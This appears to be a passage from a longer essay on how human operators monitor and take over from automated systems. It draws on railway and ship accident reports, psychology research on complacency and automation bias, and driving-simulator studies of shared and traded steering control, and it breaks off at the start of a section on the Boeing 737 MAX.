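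RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), from Britain's rail accident investigators, explains how trains lost all seven temporary speed limits. When the computer that sent the radio messages restarted, it kept the permanent limits in its memory but lost the temporary ones. It restarted itself 10 to 12 times a year, as a safe response to conflicting data. After each restart, a second computer had to resend the temporary limits. The signallers then compared the limits on their screen with a printed list and, if the two matched, clicked a button to let trains run.

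Shortly after 11 p.m. on 19 October, the radio computer restarted. The part of the second computer's program that should have sent the limits had failed, probably because of a corrupted database. That part also supplied the signallers' screen, so the screen kept showing the data from before the restart, with green flags marking every limit as in force. The program should have kept the release button disabled if the data did not match, but the failure enabled it. The signallers followed their procedure and released the trains.

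Ansaldo STS, which designed the second computer, relied on signallers to confirm its result because the computer alone did not meet European specifications. These allowed the signalling to let a train exceed its safe speed no more than twice in a billion hours of running per train. The signallers' check could work only if their screen got its data by a separate route. The specifications for the screen required it always to show the actual state of the limits, but did not state that it needed a separate route, and RAIB thought the programmers probably did not know this.

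Suppose, for illustration, that the upload fails once in 1,000 restarts, the screen is wrong once in 1,000 restarts, and signallers always notice a mismatch. If the two faults are independent, they occur together once in a million restarts, or about once in 90,000 years at 11 restarts a year. If a single underlying fault causes both, they occur together once in 1,000 restarts, or about once in 90 years.

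The designer, Ansaldo STS, had already used a simpler remedy on a French high-speed line with a similar system, where it changed the radio computer so that temporary limits survived a restart. It told investigators that it had not considered this necessary on the Cambrian lines because the signallers were checking the screen. However, the signallers' only evidence came from the faulty program.

### What the signallers and drivers could have seen

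The signallers' screen showed a clue that night. After a restart, the flags normally turned red, disappeared and came back green one at a time, but this time they all came back at once, already green. Nobody had asked the signallers to watch the flags return, and RAIB found no evidence that they noticed anything unusual. The failure would also have briefly produced an error message on a terminal in an equipment room where nobody normally worked. Neither the training nor the manual mentioned such messages. It is hard to see what more the signallers could reasonably have done.

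The drivers had better evidence, because the railway's rule book required them to know the temporary speed limits from weekly printed notices. One of those limits, north of Barmouth, had been in force since 2014. A driver who remembered it could have seen on the approach that the permitted speed on his screen was too high. The drivers of the first three trains the next morning reported nothing wrong with their displays. They may have missed the discrepancy, or slowed down from memory without reporting it.

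At about 10:02 a.m., the fourth train went through the 30 km/h limit at Barmouth at about 80 km/h, giving people at the crossing only three-eighths of the intended warning time. Nobody was hurt. The driver then reported that his display was wrong, which led a technician to discover, nearly eleven hours after the restart, that no train was getting the temporary limits.

One lesson in RAIB's report is that drivers should report inconsistencies in the information they receive. The fourth driver did so, though late. This is a fair request, but relying on drivers' memory as a safeguard is less fair. The railway had replaced trackside signs with a screen, and then needed drivers to notice when the screen left something out. A missing limit is harder to spot than a wrong one, because the display looks the same as it would where there is no temporary limit.

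Staff restored the limits that afternoon by deleting the stored data and typing the limits in again. This time they sent a test train along the line at reduced speed, and its driver confirmed that each limit appeared in the cab. This check was independent because it tested what reached the train. But nobody saved the computer's logs before the system overwrote them, so investigators could not confirm what had caused the failure. RAIB recommended a technical solution that would remove the need for signallers to verify the automatic upload.

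### The Royal Majesty, 1995

The officers of the passenger ship Royal Majesty had much longer to discover their mistake. The ship left Bermuda for Boston at about midday on 9 June 1995 and ran aground the next day on a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, with 1,509 people on board. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), it was then about 17 miles from where the officers of the watch thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

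According to a letter the NTSB (1997) issued after its investigation, the error began about 52 minutes after departure, when the cable to the ship's GPS antenna had separated enough for the satellite receiver to lose its signal. The receiver kept giving positions by switching to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one and the ship's heading and speed since then. It marked its data as invalid, but nobody had programmed the autopilot to detect the change of mode or read the marking.

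Dead reckoning of this kind does not account for sideways drift caused by wind or current. The autopilot could detect and correct such drift using real satellite positions, but it was checking its steering against estimated positions calculated from that same steering. The two agreed however far the ship had drifted, and an east-northeasterly wind and sea kept pushing it to the west-southwest.

A fail-silent receiver, which stops giving positions when it loses the satellites, would probably have been safer here. The autopilot would have had nothing to follow, and the missing data would have been easier to notice than a wrong position that looked normal.

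Ladkin, Sanders and Stuphorn (2003), in an analysis based on the NTSB's report, note that the ship also carried a Loran-C receiver. Loran-C used signals from radio stations on land to determine a ship's position, so losing a satellite antenna would not have affected it. Comparing the positions given by the two receivers would have revealed the error, provided the Loran-C set was working and in range.

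The ship grounded at most 35 hours after the cable separated, so it drifted off its track at an average of at least half a mile an hour. If the drift was steady, the two receivers' positions would have been at least two miles apart after four hours and six miles apart after twelve. The officers could have compared the receivers at any point as the discrepancy grew, whereas the operator of train 112 had only a few seconds to interpret a glimpse of something.

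This makes the case against the officers considerably stronger, but it does not clear the people who designed and fitted the equipment. The receiver had produced a usable warning, and the autopilot did not respond to it. Somebody had also moved the antenna from its original place on the radar mast several months earlier, according to a second NTSB (1997) letter. Both groups could be at fault, the officers for not comparing positions and the designers for making that comparison so necessary.

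Spoofing, the transmission of false satellite signals, could produce the same kind of error without any loss of signal. A receiver that did not detect the false signal would not switch to dead reckoning or mark its positions as invalid, so even an autopilot that could read the marking would steer the wrong course. The officers would again need evidence from outside the satellite system, such as radar, the depth of the water or a bearing on a lighthouse.

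### The chance of an unnoticed fault

A fault that self-checks miss may last until the next inspection. To calculate how likely a device is to have such a fault at any given moment, suppose that the device fails at a steady rate *r*, that self-checks immediately catch a share *c* of the failures, and that inspectors test the device at intervals of *T* and always find and repair whatever the self-checks missed.

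Unnoticed faults then arise at a rate of *r*(1 − *c*). Each is about equally likely to begin at any time between two inspections, so on average it lasts for half the interval, or *T*/2. Multiplying the rate by the average duration gives the chance that the device has an unnoticed fault at a random moment:

*r*(1 − *c*)*T*/2

This is an approximation that works when the result is small. If *m* stands for *r*(1 − *c*)*T*, the exact figure is 1 − (1 − e^(−*m*))/*m*, which is slightly lower. The chance rises over the interval, from close to zero just after an inspection to about twice the average just before the next one.

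The numbers in this table are illustrative and do not describe any real device. They assume one failure every ten years.

| Case | Share caught by self-checks | Time between effective inspections | Average chance of an unnoticed fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 90% | 3 months | 0.125%, or 1 in 800 |
| Better self-checks | 99% | 3 months | 0.0125%, or 1 in 8,000 |
| More frequent inspections | 90% | 1 month | 0.042%, or 1 in 2,400 |
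| Inspections that cannot find the fault | 90% | 16 years 8 months | About 8%, or 1 in 12 |

In the starting case, *r* is 0.1 a year, *c* is 0.9 and *T* is 0.25 years, so the chance is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.25/2 = 0.00125, or one in 800. A railway with 3,000 of these devices would have about four unnoticed faults at any time.

The interval in the last row comes from Rosslyn. When the Metro searched its archives for the NTSB, it found that the circuit there had intermittently failed to detect trains since at least October 1988, the earliest date for which it had data. Nobody recognised the problem until June 2005. The Metro's maintenance instructions called for a test every three months, but a test near one end of a circuit can miss a failure in the middle. For such a fault, *T* is the time until something else reveals it, however often technicians test the circuit.

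The formula also assumes a steady failure rate, which can be badly wrong after maintenance. At Fort Totten, the circuit began failing to detect trains when a skilled crew replaced a part and raised the power, so the danger was greatest immediately after they had worked on the circuit and tested it.

Estimating *c* is harder still, especially when designers count a person's check as a safeguard. Counting it is reasonable if the person has evidence from another source, as the two operators in the Rosslyn tunnel did when they saw a train in front of them. On the Cambrian lines, the signallers' screen depended on the program that had failed, so their check did not increase the share of such failures that anyone would catch.

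## Why operators miss failures: complacency and automation bias

Operators sometimes miss a failure even though they have the evidence to find it. The officers of the Royal Majesty, for example, had a second receiver on board and many hours to check it. People often blame such lapses on complacency, a word that suggests a fault of character. Psychologists who study automation use the term more narrowly, and some researchers think it explains nothing.

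### What the terms mean

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its real chance of failure warrants. Automation bias means following an automated cue, or its absence, instead of checking other evidence. An officer who never looks at the second receiver may be complacent, while one who notices that the two receivers disagree but follows the first because no alarm has sounded shows automation bias.

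Automation bias can lead an operator to do nothing because the machine gave no alarm (an error of omission), or to follow a wrong instruction despite better evidence (an error of commission). Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, observed both errors in a simulated flight task. Students with a reliable but imperfect monitoring aid missed more events than students who had only the gauges. Some also followed the aid's wrong advice when the gauges, which were always right, contradicted it.

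Complacency and automation bias overlap. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which presents a questionnaire on the subject, most definitions of complacency have three parts: a person monitors an automated system, checks it less often than they should, and performs worse as a result. The third part complicates assigning blame, because an operator who checks too seldom but whose performance, by luck, doesn't suffer does not count as complacent.

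Neither term fits the signallers on the Cambrian line, who had nothing else to check their screen against.

Operators also miss failures for other reasons:

| Reason | What happens | How it differs from complacency |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Lack of sleep or a long shift slows the operator | It also impairs driving by hand |
| Distraction | Another task, or a phone, takes the operator's attention | The operator may check well until the distraction begins |
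| Decline of vigilance | The operator detects fewer rare events as the watch goes on | It can affect an operator who distrusts the machine and keeps watching |
| Automation bias | The operator gives the machine's cue too much weight | The operator may look at the other evidence often enough |

These reasons usually overlap in accidents, since an operator may pick up a phone precisely because the machine seems reliable. Gawron's review of research on complacency, *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (2019), describes a study of 143 incidents reported to a US aviation safety scheme between 1986 and 1992. Failure to monitor was the main problem, most often because of distraction by another task. Over-reliance on automation was a separate and less common category. The figures may understate over-reliance, because a pilot may find it easier to admit to being busy than to having trusted the autopilot too much.

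*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* also distinguishes the decline of vigilance over time from complacency about very reliable systems. It cites research suggesting that people working with systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error. At 2,000 working hours a year, an operator would meet such a failure about once in 5,000 years, so he could not learn from experience how often to expect one.

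### The first monitoring experiments

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) published the first experimental evidence of complacency's effects in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. Participants used a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They manually kept a marker on a target and managed fuel while an automatic routine monitored the engine gauges and dealt with malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions without warning, and participants were supposed to catch them.

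For some participants, the routine always caught the same share of malfunctions, either 87.5 or 56.25 per cent. For others, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. Participants with the constant routine detected about 33 per cent of its failures, while those with the varying routine detected about 82 per cent. The difference appeared after roughly 20 minutes. When participants had only the gauges to watch, they detected failures very well, whether or not the reliability varied.

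Inability is unlikely to explain these results, because both groups had the same tasks and the same amount of time, and one of them caught most of the failures. Participants whose routine performed consistently seem to have paid less attention to it. The results do not suggest laziness either, because participants neglected the gauges when they had other work but watched them well when they had none.

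A routine that misses one malfunction in eight is also far less reliable than any an airline would buy. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) addressed this in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* by using automation that failed only once in a 30-minute session. One group did all three tasks, another only monitored the engine gauges, and a third did a simple visual vigilance task.

People doing all three tasks were worse at noticing the automation's failure than at noticing engine malfunctions when they had no automation. Both they and the people doing the simple task were more likely to notice the failure in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. The group that only monitored the gauges did equally well in both periods. The effect of time on watch therefore depends on the work.

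*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the whole task by hand. Experienced people can also rely too much on automation. Gawron describes an experiment by Riley in which a third of the pilots kept using an automatic aid throughout a period when it was failing.

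Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman developed a questionnaire to measure whether some people are especially prone to complacency. One of its 20 statements is about whether cash machines save time compared with bank tellers. In a later study of 40 students, also in Gawron's review, those who scored above the median did worse at monitoring an automated system. But they also did worse at a manual tracking task, and questionnaire scores correlated strongly with a measure of everyday absent-mindedness (0.71). The questionnaire may therefore measure general inattention as much as trust in machines, so it would be a weak basis for deciding that an operator was complacent by nature.

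### Forty minutes in a simulated car

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, found that people who monitored a simulated automated car for 40 minutes detected fewer hazards and reacted more slowly as the drive went on. Their attention faded even though driving gives a person more to look at than engine gauges do.

The same researchers ran a second study with 60 licensed drivers to find out why. The simulated car drove itself at 60 mph along a straight road in fog, passing cars stopped at junctions. About one in 19 of these stuck out about 38 cm into the driver's lane. The automation could not detect these protruding cars, so drivers had to press a button when they saw one. For half the drivers, a stopped car appeared every two seconds, and for the other half every four. The researchers also varied whether drivers could predict which side of the road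 the next car would be on.

Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) reports that accuracy fell by 7 to 21 per cent over the 40 minutes, depending on the conditions. Even in the first ten minutes, drivers detected at most 88 per cent of the hazards. Detection clearly dropped between the first and second ten-minute periods, then did not change reliably. The drop came sooner than Bainbridge's half-hour limit, but it looks more like the deterioration Strauch describes than like an impossible task.

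The researchers concluded that monitoring had overloaded the drivers, and that even someone who monitors properly gets worse at it. Drivers detected fewer hazards when the cars came faster and when they could not predict which side a hazard would be on, and they rated the work as demanding and stressful. In the university's announcement, DeLucia suggested a different explanation, that people might get used to the car driving and become complacent.

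A complacent driver is more to blame than an overloaded one, who was already concentrating as hard as he could. The evidence in this study favours overload, since boredom should have made the slower task harder. However, the overload theory also predicts that extra demands make performance decline faster over time, and the study did not clearly show this.

The task was also very unlike an ordinary drive. Drivers met a hazard every 38 or 75 seconds on average, and each stopped car was visible for only about a third of a second. The participants were students with an average age under 20. Nobody drove by hand for comparison, so the results don't show how much of the decline came from the automation and how much from watching a foggy road for 40 minutes.

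*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* compared the two kinds of driving in another simulator. Drivers began to brake or steer significantly later, and came closer to a collision, when the car was driving. There was little sign that they looked at hazards later. The time of their first look differed significantly in only one case, involving a pedestrian who never stepped out, and the researchers suspected that this difference was due to chance. If drivers see a hazard just as soon but act later, attention may be only part of the problem.

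### Drivers who saw the obstacle

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested this on a track in Sweden with 106 drivers, all Volvo employees who did not work on automation. A Volvo steered itself behind another car at up to 70 km/h for half an hour. The car in front then swerved round either a stationary inflatable car or a full rubbish bag, leaving the driver about three seconds to react.

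In the first experiment, the researchers told 30 drivers to supervise the car but gave them no reminders, and the car braked for the obstacle by itself. Eleven drivers looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a stretch, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Only six drivers tried to steer around it.

For the other 76 drivers, the car neither braked nor gave a warning. It reminded them to watch the road if they looked away too much. Sixty of them also had training beforehand, with videos, on the kinds of obstacle that the automation could not detect. The results were as follows:

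| Drivers | Preparation | Reminders | Hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Two-page manual | To watch the road | 5 |
| 30 | Training | To watch the road | 7 |
| 30 | Training | To watch the road and hold the wheel | 9 |

Altogether, 21 of the 76 drivers (28 per cent) hit the obstacle. The differences between the groups could easily be due to chance, and there is no sign that holding the wheel helped.

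Victor and colleagues emphasise that these drivers had their eyes on the obstacle. That is broadly right, but about six of the 16 trained drivers who crashed looked away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with about three of the 44 who did not crash. A brief glance away may have contributed to some of the crashes, but it cannot explain the roughly ten in which the driver did not look away.

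Most of the trained drivers who crashed said they had realised too late that they needed to act. Several had expected the car to deal with the obstacle because it had driven so well until then. On average, the drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7, against 3.8 for the others. They gave these ratings after the event, however, and may have remembered trusting the car more than they had because that helped explain the crash.

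The setting may have exaggerated the problem. There was no other traffic, the drivers knew they were in a study, and a safety driver was on board. Some drivers who crashed said that hitting the obstacle would probably not have been dangerous. The researchers said they could not tell whether drivers would do the same on a real road.

Even so, the experiment weakens the case that a driver's only duty is to watch the road. Most of these drivers were checking, and an eye-tracking camera would have recorded them as attentive, so they do not fit the narrow definition of complacency well. Their behaviour is closer to automation bias, since they treated the car's smooth progress as evidence that it would cope.

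*Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019) followed up 54 of the drivers and looked for behaviour before the obstacle appeared that could help predict who would crash. If a carmaker can recognise a driver who is unlikely to react, a design that still relies on that driver is harder to defend.

The 55 drivers who avoided the obstacle show that the task was possible for most people with this preparation, so a driver who failed cannot simply say that nobody could have done better. But more than a quarter of the drivers failed even though they had just had reminders, which makes the driver a poor final safeguard.

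### Attention as a common cause

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias and argued that attention is central to both. An operator with several tasks has to divide his attention among them. If one task is automated and seldom goes wrong, he gives more attention to the others. The longer nothing fails, the stronger this habit becomes, because he has no reason to change it. When the machine does fail, he may not look at the evidence, or he may look at it without taking it in.

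Parasuraman and Manzey's account explains the 1993 results well. The participants with a steady routine had two other tasks that needed constant work, and they benefited immediately from moving their attention to those tasks. The account fits some of Victor's drivers less well, because they appear to have seen and recognised the obstacle but wrongly predicted what the car would do about it. It would cover that mistake only if "attention" were given a broader meaning.

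Their review also found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not cure it. Training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, which affected teams as well as individuals. A second officer on the bridge may therefore make the same mistake as the first.

Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2013) combined 18 experiments and found that with more automation, people did better at routine work but were less aware of the situation and had more trouble recovering when something failed.

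After three decades of experiments, employers can hardly call such lapses unforeseeable. Researchers would expect almost any operator to check less often as the automation runs for months without a fault. Playing a game on a phone, however, is still a choice that most operators do not make.

### Moray's standard

The psychologist Neville Moray objected that researchers often inferred complacency from missed failures without establishing how often a person ought to check. In *Monitoring, Complacency, Scepticism and Eutactic Behaviour* (2003), he argued that an operator is complacent only if he checks less often than the optimal rate. An operator who checks more often is too sceptical, and one who checks at the optimal rate is what Moray called "eutactic". Even a eutactic operator misses some failures, because he has other things to watch.

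A simple model shows how this works. Suppose that each check costs the operator *k* in time and attention, that faults arise at a rate *r*, and that a fault does harm *h* for every hour that it goes unnoticed. If the operator checks every *T* hours, a fault lasts *T*/2 on average, as it does with inspections. The total cost per hour is

*k*/*T* + *rhT*/2

and it is lowest when *T* = √(2*k*/(*rh*)).

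Suppose, using invented figures, that each hour a fault goes unnoticed is 1,000 times as bad as making one check. If a fault arises once in 500 hours, the operator should check every hour. If engineers make faults 100 times rarer, he should check every ten hours. He will then take ten times as long, on average, to notice each fault, even though he is monitoring as well as he should.

The model suits slow errors, such as a ship's drift. When harm comes within seconds, as at Fort Totten, checking at intervals is useless, and the operator must either watch constantly or rely on something else.

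Moray is right that a missed failure does not prove poor monitoring. Under his standard, an operator who checked sensibly but was unlucky would not be faulted, while one who hardly ever checked would be, even if nothing went wrong. The officers of the Royal Majesty probably checked less often than any plausible optimum would require, since comparing their two receivers would have taken little effort.

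The optimal rate of checking is hard to find because the operator seldom knows how often the system fails, and for rare faults the manufacturer may not know either. An employer who accuses an operator of checking too little should at least be able to say how often the operator should have checked, and should preferably have said so beforehand.

The objection also applies to the 1993 experiment, which measured how many failures people caught but did not establish how often they should have checked. The automatic routine was about equally reliable on average in both conditions, so the constant-reliability group may have checked too little or the varying-reliability group too much. The constant-reliability group missed two-thirds of the failures, which suggests that it checked too little, but only a calculation of the time and effort each check took could settle the question.

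### The charge of circularity

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made a more radical objection in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004). They used complacency as their main example of a folk model, an everyday idea that researchers treat as a scientific explanation. They argued that such a model replaces one label with another instead of breaking the problem into measurable parts. They also argued that no evidence can prove it wrong and that people apply it to situations it was never meant to cover.

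Blaming a missed failure on complacency is circular if the only evidence that the officer was complacent is that he missed the failure. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* notes that researchers have often measured complacency as a failure to detect an error or an unacceptably slow response to one, which comes close to the same circular reasoning. The aviation safety scheme's definition, which Gawron quotes, begins with "self-satisfaction", a state of mind that flight recorders do not capture.

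French investigators suspected that the crew of an Air Inter Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in January 1992 had confused two descent modes. An entry of "33" set a descent rate of 3,300 feet a minute in one mode and a much gentler angle of 3.3 degrees in the other. Gawron's review cites a writer who used the crash as an example of pilots relying too much on automation. Calling the crew complacent leaves an airline with nothing to do except urge pilots to be careful, whereas the possible mode confusion gives the manufacturer a reason to redesign the display.

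Researchers can test for complacency by recording how often people look at a gauge and comparing this with a standard set in advance, before seeing whether they miss a failure. If people who check less often don't miss more failures, that is evidence against the theory. Dekker and Hollnagel therefore go too far if they mean that nobody can test for complacency. The difference between the constant and varying groups in 1993 was also a real result, whether or not we call it complacency, and designers can use it.

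Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied to this criticism in 2008, in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation*. They argued that a large body of experiments supported the three concepts in their title, and that researchers could measure them through behaviour, bodily signs and people's own ratings, and distinguish them from performance. For instance, someone can trust a machine too much on a day when it works perfectly, and ratings taken beforehand could reveal that.

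This is a good defence of trust as a scientific concept, but it applies only partly to complacency. A trust rating measures how a person feels about a machine, while complacency also requires checking the machine too little. Victor's trust ratings would have been stronger evidence if the drivers had given them before the obstacle appeared.

Dekker and Hollnagel's warning is the most useful for assigning blame. The word "complacent" in an accident report should carry little weight unless the investigators also state what the operator checked, how often, and what he should have done. Once they have stated these things, the word adds little. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's defence is less comfortable for employers, because if researchers can measure trust and predict its effects, an organisation that installs a very reliable system can predict them too.

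### When fewer faults reach a less alert operator

Reliable automation can make operators worse at monitoring and still make travel safer. Suppose that a system develops 1,000 faults over some long period, and that every fault missed by both the self-checks and the operator causes an accident. The figures in this table are illustrative:

| | Original system | Much better self-checks | Slightly better self-checks |
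|---|---|---|---|
| Faults caught by self-checks | 900 | 990 | 950 |
| Faults left for the operator | 100 | 10 | 50 |
| Share the operator catches | 80% | 30% | 30% |
| Faults the operator catches | 80 | 3 | 15 |
| Accidents | 20 | 7 | 35 |

With the original system, an alert operator catches 80 of the 100 faults that get past the self-checks, and the other 20 cause accidents. The much better self-checks let only ten faults through, but the operator, who now rarely sees one, catches three and misses seven. Accidents fall by almost two-thirds, even though the operator now misses most of the faults that reach him.

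If self-checks catch a share *c* of *N* faults and the operator catches a share *d* of the rest, the number of accidents is *N*(1 − *c*)(1 − *d*). The much better self-checks cut the number of remaining faults to a tenth, while the operator's chance of missing each one rises from 20 to 70 per cent, a factor of 3.5. Safety improves because the drop in remaining faults outweighs the operator's loss of alertness. In the last column, the number of remaining faults only halves, so the same loss of alertness makes the system more dangerous than before. A modest improvement in reliability can therefore do harm if it makes operators much less attentive.

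The operator's attention also prevents fewer accidents in the much better system. If he could stay as alert as before, he would catch eight of the ten remaining faults and prevent another five accidents. In the original system, the same difference in alertness would prevent 50. An employer would still want to prevent those five accidents, perhaps by giving operators regular practice, but might find it cheaper to improve the self-checks again.

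In real systems, though, the faults that good self-checks miss may be the most unusual ones, which even an alert operator would struggle to recognise. People may also use a better system more often or in worse conditions, as the Washington Metro did in 1995, and so encounter more faults. Few organisations know *d*, because they count failures that led to accidents more carefully than those an operator corrected.

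Accident investigators would see only the seven accidents. In each, they would find that the operator missed a fault that a more alert person might have caught, and each finding could be correct. Together, the findings would make it look as if operators were getting worse, although there would have been 20 accidents under the old system. The organisation that chose the new system accepted less alert operators in exchange for fewer accidents. That was sensible, but it is unfair for the organisation to take credit for the improvement and leave the operators solely responsible for the seven accidents.

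## Shared control and taking back control

An operator who notices a failure still has to take back control in time to prevent an accident. How hard this is depends on how the designers divided control between the operator and the machine. In shared control, both act on the same control at the same time. In traded control, they take turns having full control.

### Who turns the wheel

A car that steers itself uses an electric motor to turn the steering. Engineers measure the turning force, or torque, in newton metres (N m). Pulling on the rim of a steering wheel 40 cm across with a force of one newton, roughly the weight of a small apple, produces 0.2 N m.

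If the driver applies a torque *D* and the motor applies *M*, the steering receives

*D* + *pM*

where *p* is the motor's authority, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). In shared control *p* stays at 1, so the two torques add together. In traded control *p* drops to 0 when the driver pulls hard enough, and returns to 1 later.

Suppose that the motor applies 2 N m to the left, towards a motorcyclist the car has failed to detect. Under shared control, the driver must apply 2 N m to the right just to cancel this, and more to steer away. If he lets go, the car heads left again. Under traded control, a light pull removes the motor's 2 N m, and he then steers as he would in an ordinary car. (This leaves out the forces that the road exerts on the wheels.)

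For *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), George, Suryana and colleagues built both arrangements into a driving simulator at Delft University of Technology. In their version of traded control, the motor lost all authority when the driver's torque exceeded 0.2 N m, and gradually regained it once the torque had stayed below that level for more than a second.

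Shared control lets the driver feel what the automation is doing, but he has to overpower it when it is wrong. Traded control is easier to override, but the override ends automatically. If a driver swerves around a motorcyclist and then relaxes his grip, control returns to a system that may still be following the same faulty path.

### A time budget for taking over

A driver who takes over without a takeover request has to notice that something is wrong, understand that the car will not deal with it, decide whether to brake or steer, and act. With a request, the driver mostly doesn't have to notice the problem himself, but the other steps still take time. After a silent failure, the first sign of trouble may be the hazard itself. Many of the Volvo drivers who hit the obstacle on the Swedish test track had seen it, but seem to have taken too long to understand that the car would not avoid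 it.

A car travelling at speed *v* whose driver takes *t* seconds to begin braking, and which then slows at a rate *b*, stops in a distance of

*vt* + *v*²/(2*b*)

At 100 km/h, *v* is 27.8 metres a second, so the car travels about 28 metres in each second before braking starts. With firm braking on a dry road, at 7 m/s², it then takes about another 55 metres to stop. The table shows what happens if the obstacle is stationary and 100 metres ahead when the driver could first have noticed it.

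| Time before braking | Distance covered before braking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 28 m | Stops 17 m short |
| 1.5 s | 42 m | Stops 3 m short |
| 2.0 s | 56 m | Hits it at 44 km/h |
| 2.5 s | 69 m | Hits it at 67 km/h |
| 3.0 s | 83 m | Hits it at 84 km/h |

The driver has about 1.6 seconds to notice, understand, decide and move his foot. If one driver stops just in time, another who reacts half a second later hits the obstacle at 44 km/h. That is a small difference on which to base a judgement of blame. Swerving may take less room than braking, but the driver has to know that the next lane is free.

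*From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that most experiments on taking over have studied takeover requests. It also describes a few earlier experiments on silent failures. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues found that drivers braked later after a silent failure than when driving by hand. Louw and colleagues found that when lane keeping failed silently, drivers busy with another task responded more slowly and strayed further out of their lane.

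### The Delft simulator study

George and colleagues studied how much drivers felt in control and responsible under shared and traded control, and how those feelings related to how they drove. Wearing virtual-reality headsets, 24 drivers steered along a winding two-lane road, overtaking slower vehicles in the face of oncoming traffic. Each driver did one trial by hand, four with shared control and four with traded control. In all eight automated trials, the motor at some point steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the car would hit the motorcyclist unless the driver intervened.

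Drivers reacted much sooner under shared control than under traded control, by about 1.3 standard deviations. Their minimum time to collision, which is the time left before the car would hit the motorcyclist if both kept the same speed and direction, was also longer, by about a third of a standard deviation. Under traded control, drivers intervened less often and their strongest pull on the wheel was harder. The study found no clear difference in how smoothly the car moved or in how strongly driver and motor pulled against each other.

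Part of the gain in reaction time may come from how the researchers measured it. Under shared control, they recorded a reaction when the driver and the motor pulled in opposite directions, so a driver who only held the wheel steady against the motor could count as having reacted. The longer time to collision is better evidence that shared control helped, since it depends on where the car went.

After each trial, the drivers rated how much in control and how responsible they felt. They gave higher ratings for control in trials where they reacted later, although George and colleagues had expected the opposite. The researchers suggest that a late reaction needs a larger correction, which may feel more like being in charge. If the result holds up, a driver's sincere statement that he felt in control is weak evidence that he reacted in good time.

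The data did not support the researchers' further expectation that drivers who intervened more often would feel more responsible. In written answers, one participant felt less responsible when the shared steering forced him into a movement. Another felt less responsible under traded control when not touching the wheel. A third knew he was responsible even when not steering. These are single comments, but they suggest that neither arrangement reliably keeps a driver aware of his duty.

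Drivers were more likely to feel that the car understood them when the motor pulled against them less, although the car was only following a path that the researchers had recorded beforehand. A carmaker could presumably produce the same feeling by tuning the steering, without making the car any better at detecting motorcyclists.

The study has several limits as a guide to real roads:

- The participants were students and researchers aged 23 to 36, and George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary evidence for their method of evaluation.
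- The car travelled at a fixed 50 km/h, and the drivers had no pedals, so they could not brake.
- The researchers warned the drivers that the automation might cause collisions, and it then failed in every automated trial, each of which lasted less than two minutes.
- Both kinds of control were deliberately simple, and the traded version had no warnings or takeover requests.

The third limit matters most for silent failures. These drivers had little chance to become complacent, so the study measured how well people take over when they expect to have to. It did not test how well they would do after months without a fault. Shared control might help more then, because it keeps the driver's hands involved in steering, or drivers might learn to let the motor steer.

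### Displays of what the car intends

Another way to save time is to show the driver the car's mistake before it leads to a collision. Wang and colleagues tested this with 48 drivers in a simulator. All of them had driven at least 5,000 km in the past year and owned, or knew about, cars with driving automation. The researchers projected one of three displays onto the driver's view of the road, or none:

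| Display | In normal operation | During a silent failure |
|---|---|---|
| What the car detects | A coloured box surrounds each vehicle, pedestrian or traffic sign | The box round the hazard is missing |
| What the car intends | A green line shows its path for the next three to five seconds | The line runs into the hazard |
| Both | Boxes and line together | Either or both of these signs |

Each driver experienced six silent failures. In three, the hazard was in plain view, such as roadworks ahead. In the other three, the hazard was hidden at first, such as a pedestrian behind a parked car.

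Wang and colleagues report that the displays improved takeovers by making drivers more aware of the situation. Showing what the car detected increased awareness the most, while showing its planned actions increased trust the most.

The trust ratings from the Swedish track suggest that more trust may not help drivers when the car is about to hit something. A carmaker that chose a display by how much its customers trusted it could pick the less helpful one.

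The two signs of failure also differ in what the driver must notice and when. He has to notice that a box is missing, as train drivers on the Cambrian line had to notice a missing speed limit. A line running into a pedestrian is visible evidence of a mistake, but it may appear late. At 100 km/h, a line that shows the next three seconds reaches 83 metres ahead. Braking takes 55 metres, so a driver who first notices the conflict at the end of the line has one second to start braking. With a five-second line, he has about three.

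Only six of the 48 drivers were tested with each combination of display and lighting, so comparisons between the displays are less reliable than they may seem from the total. The experiment also covered only failures that such a display can reveal. If the car detects a pedestrian and plans to stop, but the brakes do not work, the display's boxes and line will look normal.

### The 737 MAX

In the Boeing 737 MAX, a program called MCAS could repeatedly take control back from the pilots, which is a kind of traded control. It could tilt the horizontal stabiliser, a movable surface at the tail, to push the nose down. Boeing added MCAS so that the aircraft would handle like earlier 737s when its nose was high. It worked only while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up.

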